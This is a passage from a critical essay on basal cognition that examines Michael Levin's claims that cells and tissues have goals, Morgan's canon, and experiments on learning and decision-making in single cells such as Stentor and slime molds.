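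Suppose that each cell in a limb stump compares itself only with its neighbors, and divides whenever a part that should lie between them is missing. The limb would fill in and growth would stop once no gaps were left, although nothing had registered the limb's length. The cognitive light cone would then be only a few cells wide. Levin argues that the setpoints are organ-sized because a single cell can't have the length of a limb. But a limb can have a length without anything in the tissue measuring it.

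The time axis has the same problem, since a process can last two months without anything in it aiming two months ahead. The light cone can describe the size of a goal only after someone has established what the goal is, so it can't test whether a tissue has one. Levin also uses the cone to describe cancer as a shrinking of a cell's goal, from maintaining the organ to maintaining itself.

### Small triggers and large results

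To judge persuadability, Levin and Resnik compare the effort and information an engineer puts in with the result. They call this ratio "a reliable indicator" of whether the engineer has found the right level at which to deal with a system. They cite experiments that induced whole eyes, and one in which a 24-hour treatment led a leg to regrow over the next year and a half.

A jukebox scores well on this measure. Choosing one of 128 records takes seven bits, and the machine then plays three minutes of music. The output is large because the record already contains the music. Living things also contain large programs with small triggers. In fruit flies, a mutation that switches on a single gene in the head can produce legs where the antennae should be. This intervention is about as small as they get, but it changes the fly's hardware, which is how you control something on the clock's rung. Getting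 a large effect from a small input therefore doesn't show that a system has a goal, or even which rung it is on.

Levin distinguishes triggering from persuading at the top of the scale, where he says people are moved by arguments and "not merely triggered by signals", but he needs the same distinction lower down. Levin and Resnik supply part of it when they answer the objection that they mistake complexity for intelligence. They reply that looking complex or unpredictable is not evidence of intelligence, and that only experiments that disturb a system can reveal what problems it can solve, which is a much better test than the ratio.

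Suppose a brief drug treatment starts a limb growing, and a week later the experimenter cuts off half of the new growth. A fixed program would carry on from the step it had reached, and the limb would end up short or missing its middle. A system that corrects toward a setpoint would rebuild what was missing and stop at the normal length. One such regrowth would not rule out a fixed program, because evolution could have added an instruction to restart growth after an injury. The experimenter would have to vary the size, place and timing of the cut, and include disturbances that the animal's ancestors are unlikely to have met.

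Nagel's marble would still pass this test, so the experimenter also has to find the supposed setpoint, change only that, and repeat the injuries. If the tissue has a goal, it should now regrow a different limb after the same cut. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with a mechanism that stores and stabilizes information about their goals.

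### Intelligence as search efficiency

A more recent measure comes with a formula. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, define intelligence as efficiency in searching for a solution:

*K* = log₁₀(*B* / *A*)

Here *B* is the expected amount of a resource needed to reach the goal by blind search, meaning a random walk through the possible states, and *A* is the amount the organism uses. The resource can be time, energy or anything else that adds up. If *K* is 0, the organism does no better than chance, and each additional point means it is ten times more efficient.

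Before calculating *K*, a researcher has to specify a problem space. This consists of the states the system can be in, the moves between them, the moves physics rules out, a way to score how good each state is, and a horizon (how many steps ahead the system looks).

The simplest case in the paper is an amoeba crawling 100 micrometers toward a chemical signal. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate that a randomly wandering amoeba would need 15,000 to 20,000 seconds and that a real one needs about 100, which gives a *K* of 2.2 to 2.3. They acknowledge that another standard formula for the random walk would halve the wandering amoeba's time and lower *K* to about 1.9 or 2.0. The 100 seconds also looks optimistic, because they say elsewhere that the amoeba extends a protrusion of about 3 micrometers every 15 seconds. At that pace the trip would take around 500 seconds, and *K* would be about 1.5.

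These differences are small on a logarithmic scale, and the size of the dish could make a larger one. In a wide dish, a random walker can drift away from the food and take far longer to find it, while an amoeba following the signal takes the same time as before. The amoeba's *K* would then go up only because the dish was bigger.

Their other case is a flatworm in water containing barium chloride, which blocks potassium channels. Most worms' heads disintegrate within three days, and by day 37 the worms have grown new heads that tolerate barium. About 2,700 gene transcripts differ in abundance between the new heads and normal ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm had to change the right ten of these together, out of about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible sets of ten. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ years. The worm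 took 37 days, so *K* is about 21.

They call this estimate very conservative, but nothing in the experiment shows that the number of genes is ten. Changing only that number in their calculation gives the following results.

| Genes that must change together | Time for the blind search | *K* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 hours | −1.5 |
| 2 | 45 days | 0.1 |
| 3 | 112 years | 3.0 |
| 5 | 41 million years | 8.6 |
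| 10 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21.3 |

If two genes were enough, the worm would do about as well as chance, and if one were enough, it would do worse. The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. If one combination in a million worked, *K* would fall sharply. If the blind search drew from all 138,026 of the worm's known coding sequences, *K* would rise to about 38.

A deeper problem is that a falling stone can have a higher *K* than the amoeba. If the stone drops five meters and each centimeter counts as a step, it reaches the ground in 500 steps, whereas a random walker that could move up or down would need about 250,000. That gives the stone a *K* of 2.7, or 3.7 if the steps are millimeters. Chis-Ciure and Levin could reply that they require the random walker to obey the same physical constraints as the agent. If gravity is one of those constraints, the walker can only fall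 too, and *K* drops to zero.

But a skeptic can do the same to the flatworm. Levin points out that flatworms never meet barium in nature, but barium disturbs the voltage of their cells, and cells may well have evolved standard responses to that kind of disturbance. The formula doesn't specify whether to count those responses as constraints, which would leave the worm little to search, or as the worm's strategy, which would make it look brilliant.

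The horizon estimates are even less secure. Chis-Ciure and Levin give the amoeba a horizon of one step, based on the 0.3 seconds a signal takes to diffuse across the cell. They give the flatworm about 22,000 steps by counting each second of a six-hour stage in its stem cells' division cycle as one step. They describe the difference as an expansion in "predictive depth", but taking six hours to do something is different from looking six hours ahead. By their reasoning, chilling a flatworm would increase its predictive depth, because cold slows cell division.

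They acknowledge much of this, saying that the measure is only as good as its baseline, that the horizons are educated guesses, and that *K* isn't the same as cognition in the full sense. They see an advantage in forcing researchers to state their assumptions, and nobody could draw up the table above from a vague claim that flatworms are clever. *K* seems most useful for comparing two organisms, or one organism under two treatments, in an agreed problem space. It doesn't show that an organism has a goal, because the researcher specifies the goal as part of the problem space before calculating *K*.

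*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), which Levin co-wrote, makes a related point about the slime mold *Physarum*. The slime mold spreads out irregularly in the open, but in a maze containing food it settles into short paths between the pieces of food. The paper argues that the organism and the experimenter's maze produce this solution only together. A high *K* for the slime mold is therefore partly due to how the experimenter built the maze.

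### Goals in a sorting algorithm

A useful measure of agency should score some systems at zero, and Levin has helped test this by looking for agency in a very simple system. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, adapted three procedures that computer science students learn for putting numbers in order. Normally a single program with access to the whole list moves the numbers. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each of 100 numbers its own rule. In the simplest version, a number swaps places with a neighbor if the two are out of order. They also "froze" some numbers so that these could not move even when the rule required it.

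The lists still sorted themselves, and with frozen numbers they ended with fewer errors than the ordinary programs. The paper also reports two competencies that the rules did not specify. One is delayed gratification, in which a list becomes less sorted for a while before becoming more sorted. Zhang and colleagues scored this by subtracting the size of each dip from the gain that followed, then dividing the result by the size of the dip. In the simplest version, the average score was 0.24 with no frozen numbers and 0.37 with three. They take the increase as evidence that the list backtracks in response to obstacles.

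However, most of that score was present without any obstacles. An obstacle can also cause more detours without anything in the list aiming to get around it, just as a boulder diverts a stream. Zhang and colleagues describe the rules as "purely open-loop with no feedback", because no step checks whether a move has helped. Earlier in the paper, they say living tissue is different because it corrects its errors. The list as a whole therefore lacks the feature Levin uses to define an agent, although each number's rule compares it with its neighbors.

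The other competency is clustering. When the experimenters mixed numbers following two different rules, those with the same rule tended to gather partway through the sort, although no number could detect which rule another was following. On a measure that starts at 0.5 for a random mixture, one pair of rules peaked at 0.72. In control runs, where the two groups had different labels but the same rule, the peak for that pair was 0.65, so the effect is real but smaller than the 0.72 suggests. Zhang and colleagues suggest the ordinary explanation that numbers following the faster rule reach their places first.

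When they allowed repeated numbers, so that clusters could survive to the end, the same pair reached 0.69. They say this shows emergent behavior can "aim for a specific parameter value". But they infer the aim from where the list ended up, which is the circular reasoning DiFrisco and Gawne complain about. To test for an aim, someone would have to push the clustering above and below 0.69 partway through and see whether it returned to that value.

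From this study, Zhang and colleagues predict that if biologists mixed stem cells from two flatworm species in one body, each species' cells would form islands. They know of no other model that predicts an outcome here, so the experiment would be worth doing. But they made the prediction by mixing two rules and watching what happened, which someone could do without thinking of the numbers as having goals.

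The paper could be evidence that minimal agency is more common than anyone thought, or equally that the criteria are too loose. If a rule for swapping neighbors is enough for "basal intelligence", then we learn very little about a cell by saying it has basal intelligence.

### What TAME excludes

Levin and Resnik say that a system needs at least persistence and plasticity to have any intelligence, so a thermostat qualifies but a lump of granite or a diamond does not. They therefore reject panpsychism, the view that all matter has some degree of mind. Levin also excludes the thermos flask, which keeps hot things hot and cold things cold, because no theory of what it knows would predict its behavior better than thermodynamics does.

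Granite and diamonds are easy to exclude because they are inert. A broken alum crystal is harder to exclude because, in a saturated solution, it grows fastest at the break until its flat faces are complete again. It reaches the same shape from many different injuries, which looks like persistence and plasticity. Levin could exclude it for the same reason as the thermos, since chemistry predicts its growth well. His test therefore relies mostly on usefulness to exclude such cases, because persistence and plasticity alone include too much, as Nagel found with the marble.

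Levin and Resnik list 26 traits associated with intelligence, from persistence to morality, and describe goal-directedness as a family-resemblance concept rather than seeking a strict definition. Instances of such a concept overlap in various ways without all sharing one feature. This is reasonable for a word like "intelligence", but it makes the concept harder to test because a system that lacks one trait can often qualify through others.

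They also answer the complaint that tissues are "simply following the rules of chemistry" by saying that brains are too. This is right, so finding a chemical mechanism does not rule out a goal, but it leaves open which chemical systems have goals. They respond to those who find it odd to look for cognition without a brain by arguing that ion channels and neurotransmitters are much older than brains, and that bacteria already use similar signals. But shared parts are weak evidence of a shared function, since a radio and a computer both contain transistors but do very different things.

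Some critics worry that mental language would undo decades of work on materialist explanations. Levin and Resnik reply that they don't assume irreducible minds and that they expect mental terms to be compatible with physics. Others ask why biologists should give up approaches that already work. Levin and Resnik don't want them to, and say that the best explanation for some simple cases, such as homeostasis, might not mention agency. This concession is surprising because their standard example of a minimal agent, the thermostat, works by homeostasis.

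### Who decides whether there is a goal

The concession makes more sense if agency depends partly on who is looking. Levin and Resnik write that detecting agency is "fallible, observer-dependent (not objective), and empirical". Goals could still be real even if detecting them depends on the observer, just as a radio station broadcasts whether or not you have a receiver that can pick it up. Calling detection fallible even suggests that there is a fact about whether agency is present, which an observer can get wrong.

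By their definition, as on Levin's Tufts University page, a goal exists wherever goal-based tools work well. How well they work depends on the user, the user's aims and the other tools available. Levin calls TAME a variant of Dennett's intentional stance, and Chis-Ciure and Levin say that claims about a system's cognition are "observer-relative" and not a unique ground truth. TAME's definition of goals is therefore an as-if view. Bourrat and Barron, however, cite Chis-Ciure and Levin's paper as an example of the opposite view, that cells are genuinely goal-directed.

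They have some excuse, because the same works contain claims that sound literal. Levin writes that attributing agency can improve prediction "by recognizing the true features of the systems". Levin and Resnik include mental representation in their list of traits, and one of their examples is flatworm tissue that stores a memory of what to build after an injury. Whether tissue stores such a memory can't depend on the observer, any more than whether a disk stores a photograph.

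Persuadability can be objective without being a hidden inner property. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs and harmless to most people, so whether it is poisonous depends on who eats it, but its effect on each isn't a matter of opinion. Similarly, it could be an objective fact that a certain drug is the easiest way for a laboratory with certain equipment to get a two-headed flatworm. This may be the most defensible version of TAME. But the objective fact here is how easy a system is to control, and the jukebox example shows that a system can be easy to control without having a goal.

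Levin goes further and recommends dropping the quotation marks around mental terms. He sees no absolute difference between saying that a system knows something and saying that it "knows" it, only a difference in how useful the model is. That would make human goals as-if too, which many people will find hard to accept. Someone with a toothache wants it to stop, whether or not saying so helps anybody predict what they will do. The view also risks a regress. Levin and Resnik say that the best detector of agency is another agent. If being an agent required an observer, that observer would need another observer, and so on.

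The claim that flatworm tissue literally has goals doesn't depend on Levin's two scales, persuadability and the cognitive light cone. An experiment that located a setpoint in the tissue would support the claim even if both scales were useless. The scales could also guide good research if no tissue had a setpoint. Levin says that his hypotheses about how electrical networks control anatomy don't depend on accepting that minds are everywhere.

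## Morgan's canon and the charge of anthropodenial

*Stentor roeseli* is a single-celled pond organism, shaped like a trumpet and just big enough to see with the naked eye. It anchors itself to algae with mucus and sweeps food toward its mouth by beating tiny hairs called cilia. In 1906 the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described how it reacts when someone repeatedly squirts an irritating powder at it. First it bends away. If the powder keeps coming, it changes the beat of its cilia, then contracts onto its base, and finally lets go and swims off.

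This behavior fits two descriptions. The more natural one is that the cell tries low-effort remedies first and decides to leave when they fail. The other is that one reaction gives way to the next without the cell deciding anything. When the evidence fits both, a biologist has to accept the one that attributes a decision to the cell, the simpler one or neither. Psychologists have argued since the 1890s over how to make that choice for animals.

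### What Morgan meant by higher and lower

The best-known rule comes from Conwy Lloyd Morgan's *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894). Morgan's canon is that you should not explain an action by "a higher psychical faculty" when "one which stands lower in the psychological scale" would explain it. The online encyclopedia OECS reproduces Morgan's drawing of his dog opening a gate by lifting the latch with its head. The dog first lifted the latch by accident and then learned to repeat what had worked, but someone who saw only the finished trick might think the dog understood latches. Morgan thought that learning by association explained most of what animals do.

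Morgan used "lower" to mean earlier in mental evolution, not simpler to describe. He pointed out that the simplest explanation of an animal's action is often the one we would give for a person's, and that science regularly rejects the simplest explanation. For example, a sudden crack in the earth would be a simpler explanation of the Colorado canyon than ages of erosion. He also allowed higher explanations wherever there was independent evidence that the animal had the higher faculty.

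Philosophers have usually thought Morgan's argument for his canon fails. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, disagree, although they don't defend the canon itself. On their reading, Morgan assumes that an organism with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty already produces a behavior, that behavior gives no reason to think the higher one evolved. The higher faculty might still have been useful elsewhere in the organism's life, so a biologist would have to look at more than one behavior.

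Some of Morgan's opponents held that every human faculty must exist in rudimentary form in the simplest creatures. Morgan replied that this follows only if higher faculties can't evolve from lower ones. Anyone who denies that they can must either credit the amoeba with every human faculty in miniature or deny that evolution produced the higher ones. Levin, who thinks that human goals grew from minimal goals in simple feedback circuits, comes close to the first option.

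Morgan himself preferred not to judge creatures so unlike us. He imagined a chronometer trying to work out the psychology of other timepieces. It could reason fairly safely about other chronometers, but a kitchen clock, with its weights and pendulum, might work differently. He recommended the same caution about insects, worms and the amoeba, which he wrongly thought had a nervous system.

### Jennings, Loeb and a golf-course pond

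Jennings's main opponent was the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who explained simple behavior by tropisms, or forced movements. When light falls more strongly on one side of an animal, for example, the two sides move unequally and the body turns until the light is even, without the animal choosing to face it. On this account, *Stentor*'s response would depend on the stimulus acting on the cell at that moment. Jennings thought the cell's internal condition had to matter too, since the same stimulus produced different responses.

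Between a tropism and a decision there is a third possibility, in which the cell merely switches between internal states.

| Account | What determines the response | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Tropism | The present stimulus | The same dose always brings the same response, and a strong enough first dose makes the cell leave at once |
| State-switching | The stimulus and an internal state that chance or earlier events can change | Responses to the same dose vary, but not according to what the cell stands to lose by leaving |
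| Decision | A comparison of what staying and leaving are likely to bring | At the same dose, the cell holds on longer where food is plentiful |

For decades, biologists who worked on *Stentor* and its relatives mostly dismissed Jennings's observations. In 1967 two psychologists tried and failed to reproduce them. They couldn't get *S. roeseli*, so they used *S. coeruleus*, which tends to swim away rather than stay still. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, used *S. roeseli*. Jennings's powder rarely provoked a response, so they squirted plastic beads from a fine glass needle and filmed what happened.

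Before the beads were added, only 10 of 70 cells showed any of the four responses, and nine of those ten only bent or changed the beat of their cilia. After stimulation, 44 cells detached, all after contracting. Few cells went through the whole sequence, but milder responses usually came before contraction. Of the 44 cells that both contracted and gave at least one of the two milder responses, 40 gave a milder one first, compared with about 22 expected if either order were equally likely.

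This confirms the behavior and counts against the crudest tropism account. In one case, Dexter and colleagues gave two cells the same pulse and got different responses. However, the bead solution also contained sodium azide, a poison, and they acknowledge that it may have built up over several pulses. If it did, the later stimuli were stronger, and a tropism might explain why the later responses were stronger too. Loeb also allowed for changes in an animal's chemistry, since he had changed how small crustaceans respond to light by adding acid to their water. With that allowance, his account is hard to distinguish from state-switching.

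The study's most striking claim is that a cell chooses between contracting again and detaching as if by tossing a fair coin. If *p* is the chance of detaching after each contraction, the share of cells still attached after *k* contractions should be (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*, and the data fit this well with *p* = 0.50. But the calculation covers only the 44 cells that eventually detached. Another 26 were still attached when their records ended, including one that had contracted 20 times.

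Across all 70 cells in the published list of responses, however, the share that detached fell with each contraction. Sixty-nine cells contracted at least once, and 25 of them (36 percent) detached before contracting again. Of the 33 that contracted a second time, 9 (27 percent) then detached, as did 3 of the 18 (17 percent) that contracted a third time. These numbers are small, and some records may have stopped just before a cell detached. But the share still falls, from 43 to 33 to 20 percent, if we leave out the cells whose records ended at each step.

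The odds that a cell leaves after a disturbance are probably not 50-50. The cells also show no sign of losing patience, which would make them more likely to leave with each disturbance. The chance of leaving may fall simply because cells differ and those most likely to leave go first.

Dexter and colleagues call the sequence decision-making because a cell "changes its mind" when it gets similar stimulation repeatedly, but state-switching meets that definition equally well. They suggest that the milder responses evolved so that a cell could avoid leaving a place with plenty of food, but they didn't vary the food to see whether cells then stayed longer. Even if cells did, a skeptic could propose one more internal state, "well fed", with its own chance of detaching. An experimenter would need to vary the food, the irritation and the difficulty of resettling separately, and check whether the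 cell trades them off consistently in combinations it hasn't met before.

### Two ways to be wrong

In 1999 the primatologist Frans de Waal criticized what he called anthropodenial, refusing in advance to see humanlike traits in other animals. He thought this was as much a mistake as seeing such traits where they don't exist. Levin extends the complaint to cells and tissues. He says "teleophobia", the fear of goal language, leads scientists to miss real cognition, at a "huge opportunity cost" to medicine, engineering and ethics. His example is networks of genes that switch one another on and off. Biologists usually assume they have to rewire such a network to change its behavior. But in computer models some networks learn by association, so Levin proposes trying to train real ones with timed pulses of drugs.

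Saying that *Stentor* decides when it doesn't is a false positive, and denying that it decides when it does is a false negative. Morgan thought that underrating an animal did little practical harm, unlike underrating a neighbor, whereas Levin thinks the harm is enormous. They therefore disagree about how much harm a false negative does, as well as how likely it is.

Let *p* now be the probability that *Stentor* decides, *f* the cost of a false positive and *m* the cost of a false negative. If you have to act on one view or the other, you do better to act as if it decides when

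*p* > *f* / (*f* + *m*)

Suppose a laboratory wastes one month if it pursues the idea that *Stentor* decides and the idea is false, and loses nine months of progress if it ignores the idea and the idea is true. The idea is then worth pursuing if its probability is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent. Suppose biologists initially give it a 5 percent chance, which is too low. Then someone finds that well-fed sites make cells hold on longer, a result that has an 80 percent chance of appearing if *Stentor* decides and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. The probability rises to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17 percent, so the laboratory should go ahead.

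The same 17 percent would be far too low for a textbook to state that *Stentor* decides. If misleading students and leaving them uninformed are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. The starting probability matters just as much. A psychologist might reasonably start at 50 percent for a chimpanzee, and evidence of the same strength would then raise the probability to 80 percent.

Levin's argument about missed discoveries therefore supports running more experiments on cells, especially cheap ones. It can't support the claim that cells literally have goals, because missing a discovery would be just as great a loss whether or not they do. An experimenter can also test an idea without believing it.

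The history of *Stentor* does show that false negatives can last. According to Scientific American, Jeremy Gunawardena suggested at laboratory meetings for years that someone repeat Jennings's experiment, until two colleagues took it up on nights and weekends, without funding. But biologists had wrongly dismissed the behavior itself, which anyone could have checked without holding a view on whether cells decide.

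### Criticism and defense of the canon

In *Against Morgan's Canon*, the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick distinguishes four versions of the canon. The prohibitive version bans all mental explanations of animal behavior, which Morgan never did. Under the conservative version, a biologist who can't tell whether *Stentor* decides should conclude that it doesn't. The restraining version only forbids the biologist from concluding that it does. The cautionary version is a reminder that researchers have fooled themselves before, as with Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language.

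Fitzpatrick rejects the conservative version because a biologist with inconclusive data can stay neutral. He adds that this version could have delayed Karl von Frisch's discovery that honeybees tell one another where food is by dancing. For decades, von Frisch could not rule out the lower explanation that bees just followed the scent of returning foragers. The restraining version avoids this problem but puts the burden of proof only on higher explanations. Researchers have also accepted lower explanations on thin evidence, as when many psychologists assumed that conditioning explained all animal behavior. Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with a symmetrical rule against endorsing either explanation until the evidence favors it over the other. The philosopher Elliott Sober similarly thinks that empiricism is the only protection anyone needs.

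Buckner writes in *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and 'Mere Association'* that psychologists have long accepted a cognitive explanation of animal behavior only after ruling out an associative one. In later work he identified another bias, which he called "anthropofabulation," the habit of measuring animals against an inflated picture of human thought. A fair comparison would set *Stentor* beside ordinary human choices. People often leave a noisy restaurant out of irritation, on an impulse they couldn't have predicted, and nobody doubts that they decided to go. *Stentor* might likewise be deciding, even though its choices look partly random and it gives no sign of considering reasons. It might still fall short of the human case, since people do trade off the noise against the food.

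Defenders of the canon can appeal to probability. Shettleworth argues that it makes sense to prefer processes already known to be common. Fitzpatrick answers that this doesn't justify a general rule, because what is likely varies from species to species. OECS suggests a compromise: apply the canon where researchers already know that a species has the lower capacity. This suits *Stentor*, which has electrically excitable membranes and can habituate, so its past can change its later responses. State-switching therefore requires little beyond the capacities it is known to have, whereas comparing future prospects would require more.

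The canon can also improve experiments by making researchers look for ordinary causes, which they failed to do in some studies of plant learning. Fitzpatrick's rule would require the same, but only if researchers thought of those causes. Researchers who use the canon can still admire clever invertebrates. Morgan himself marveled at a digger wasp that used a pebble as a hammer (*Morgan's ghosts*, 2025).

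### Close and distant relatives

De Waal and Sober point out that evolutionary history sometimes gives us reason to prefer the higher explanation. Suppose that humans and chimpanzees console a distressed companion in much the same way. A single psychological mechanism inherited from their common ancestor would require one evolutionary change, while two different mechanisms would probably require two. Other things being equal, the single mechanism is more plausible.

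This reasoning gives much less support to the idea that cells decide. The ancestors of humans and of *Stentor* separated more than a billion years ago, and yeasts are closer relatives of ours than *Stentor* is. If the ability to decide arose once, in the common ancestor, then any descendant lineage that lacks it must have lost it. Even with only two losses, that makes three changes, whereas separate origins in humans and *Stentor* require two. Even *S. coeruleus*, in the same genus, didn't go through the sequence in the 1967 experiments.

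Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims want researchers in basal cognition to take more care over whether similar capacities come from a common ancestor or evolved separately. Levin could correctly reply that a capacity can be real in both lineages even if it evolved separately, as flight did in bats and birds. But in that case the evidence that *Stentor* has the capacity must come from *Stentor* itself, because its shared ancestry with humans no longer supports the claim.

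### Whether a cell can literally decide

In her 2018 book *Pieces of Mind*, the philosopher Carrie Figdor argued that biologists who say simple organisms decide or prefer things often mean it literally, and that they may be right. She relied on mathematical models. In one model of human decisions, evidence for each option builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold, and the person then acts. The model predicts how long people take and how often they make mistakes, and it also works for fruit flies choosing between odors. Figdor thought scientists had discovered something about what deciding is, and that flies do it too, much as people once discovered that whales are mammals.

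By that standard, *Stentor* does poorly. If irritation built up toward a threshold over successive contractions, a cell should become more likely to leave with each one, but it doesn't. Its chance of leaving stays fixed, like an atom's chance of radioactive decay. Nobody thinks that uranium atoms decide anything, so a shared equation can't be enough on its own to show that a cell does.

Figdor has since become a skeptic about basal cognition. As Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims explain, she objects that researchers can model bacteria and animals with the same feedback equations while leaving out how the behaviors are related by descent or by concept. This objection is compatible with her earlier view if the equations are only part of what makes two cases of deciding alike.

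The philosopher John Wilkins made a broader objection in *Do bacteria think?* (2007), a post on his blog Evolving Thoughts. Suppose someone notices ants doing something that resembles baseball and calls it "ant baseball". The name does no harm until someone uses the official rules of baseball to predict what the ants will do next. Wilkins thinks talk of bacterial cognition leads to the same mistake. For *Stentor*, the risk is that someone reads "decides" and assumes the cell foresees the results of leaving, which no one has shown.

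Others set a higher bar for literal use. According to Sims, in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, the philosopher Fred Adams accepts behavior as cognitive only if it comes from states with conceptual content, roughly thoughts that represent something as being a certain way. Adams regards what bacteria do as a hardwired response. Sims replies that cognitive scientists study much that doesn't meet this condition. He prefers a scale based on how far into the future an organism's internal states are directed. Biologists could at least apply that scale to *Stentor* by checking whether a cell ever contracts or leaves in response to a harmless signal that irritation is coming.

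## Learning and memory experiments on single cells

Biologists have looked for learning in single cells for more than a century, both simple kinds that involve only one stimulus and learning by association. A *Stentor* cell would have learned by association if it contracted at a harmless signal because irritation had followed that signal before. The results matter to the debate about goals because a cell that learns must keep a record of its past, and a setpoint also has to be stored.

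Behavior can change with experience for reasons that have little to do with learning. In a 1940 experiment, *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond swimmer covered in cilia, got faster at escaping from a tube by swimming down, and seemed to have learned the way out. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) describes a later study in which *Stentor* cells swam down more often even when the exit was at the top.

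### The controls that define learning

Habituation is the weakening of a response as a harmless stimulus is repeated. *Ethanol alters mechanosensory habituation in C. elegans* gives the usual definition, which excludes weakening caused by fatigue or by sensory adaptation, in which the sense receptors become less sensitive. An experimenter who taps a cell until it stops contracting therefore still has to rule out these causes. If the cell contracts again after a rest, the taps haven't permanently damaged it, but tired cells also recover with rest. To test for fatigue, the experimenter has to try a harder tap or a different stimulus while the cell is still not responding to the original tap, because a cell too tired to contract won't respond to the new stimulus either.

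Tests of associative learning need another control. In Pavlovian conditioning, a neutral signal comes to produce a response because it predicts something good or bad, as when a dog salivates at a bell that precedes food. A dog might also salivate at the bell because food has made the dog more excitable in general. To rule this out, a second group of dogs should get the same number of bells and meals, but at separate times. Pairing a bell with food also doesn't make the bell informative if food is just as common without it, and animals don't become conditioned to the bell in that case.

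### Slime molds and quinine

The slime mold *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with millions of nuclei. According to *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023), it can cover 900 square centimeters and crawl up to five centimeters an hour. It slows down when it meets quinine, which is bitter and harmless at low doses. In 2016 Boisseau and colleagues used this response to test for habituation. *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* describes how each slime mold had to cross a bridge of agar jelly once a day to reach fresh food. Only some of the bridges contained quinine.

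Over several days, the slime molds on quinine bridges stopped hesitating. They hesitated again after a break from quinine, and those that had grown used to either quinine or caffeine still hesitated at the other. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network in plasmodium* reports a later repeat of the quinine experiment by a separate group, which found habituation after four days.

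Slime molds can also fuse, and one that has habituated can pass the effect to one that hasn't. This could be a simple transfer of chemicals. Other experiments suggest that habituation depends on the slime mold absorbing and retaining the unpleasant chemical. If the memory is quinine stored inside the cell, fusion would pass it on by mixing the cells' contents. Stored quinine would also explain why a slime mold habituated to quinine still avoids caffeine, so testing with a second chemical rules out fatigue but not this explanation.

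The repeat study suggests that absorbed quinine isn't the whole explanation. The tubes that carry fluid around the slime mold mostly formed a branching tree on the first day and changed to a mesh as training went on. Cutting the tubes after training changed the slime mold's behavior, although it shouldn't remove quinine that the cell has absorbed. Cutting also injures the slime mold, so the relevant comparison is with untrained ones cut in the same way.

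### Stentor and repeated taps

*Stentor coeruleus*, a relative of the species whose avoidance sequence Jennings described, contracts into a ball when something taps its dish. After enough taps it habituates and stops contracting. A habituated cell still contracts at a harder tap, so tiredness doesn't explain the change. Weak taps also produce habituation faster than strong ones, even though strong taps should be more tiring.

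When a group of *Stentor* cells is tapped repeatedly, the share that contracts falls gradually. In *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, Rajan, Makushok and colleagues followed cells individually and found that 20 of 22 switched abruptly from responding to most taps to responding to few. No cell showed a second such switch. The group's curve is smooth because different cells switch at different times. Those times fit a model in which each cell has the same chance of switching at every tap.

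Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, ran a much larger experiment. They gave cells 60 taps, let them rest for one to five hours, and gave them 60 more. They tested 100 cells at each of 12 combinations of tap interval and rest period. With taps a minute apart, the switch was again abrupt, but at longer intervals the decline was more gradual.

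They also found that cells habituate faster the second time. When taps came a minute apart, with an hour's rest between series, a typical cell took 11 taps to fall to half its starting response in the first series and about a third fewer in the second. Other laboratories had seen this effect too, but one of the paper's reviewers had long suspected that it was only incomplete recovery. After an hour, these cells had indeed regained only about 70 percent of their original responsiveness.

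Ramdas and colleagues dealt with this by comparing the two series at equal levels of response. Suppose a cell's chance of contracting reaches 50 percent at some point in each series. If the second series started further down the same curve, the chance should fall equally fast from that point in both. It didn't, so the cells must have kept some other trace of the first series. The reviewer found this convincing, and Ramdas and colleagues have agreed to be more cautious about how quickly that trace fades.

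Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, blocked protein production and found that cells habituated to repeated taps faster and stayed habituated longer. They think the taps inactivate touch receptors on the cell's surface and that the cell has to make new protein to forget. When a habituated cell divides, its offspring can still ignore the taps.

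The definition of habituation excludes sensory adaptation, but if *Stentor* ignores taps because its touch receptors have become less sensitive, that looks like sensory adaptation. Some evidence for habituation is that tapping one part of the cell makes the whole cell less responsive, so the receptors aren't simply wearing out where they are touched. But the distinction comes from animals with separate sense organs, nerves and muscles, and it is hard to apply to a single cell that performs the functions of all three.

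### A circuit that habituates

A few reactions are enough to produce most of this behavior. Suppose that each tap makes a cell produce one unit of an inhibitor, which weakens the response to later taps, and that a fifth of the inhibitor breaks down each minute. If *m* is the amount present just before a tap and the taps come once a minute, the amount before the next one is

*m*′ = 0.8 × (*m* + 1)

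Let the strength of the response be *s* / (*s* + *m*), where *s* is the strength of the tap. An ordinary tap has strength 1.

| Tap | Inhibitor before the tap | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 100% |
| 2nd | 0.8 | 56% |
| 3rd | 1.4 | 41% |
| 10th | 3.5 | 22% |
| 30th | 4.0 | 20% |
| After 20 minutes' rest | 0.06 | 95% |

If the 30th tap were ten times as strong, the response would be 71 percent, so the circuit isn't exhausted. It would also still respond to a different stimulus if that stimulus had its own inhibitor. The circuit therefore passes the tests for habituation using one chemical, without needing a plan.

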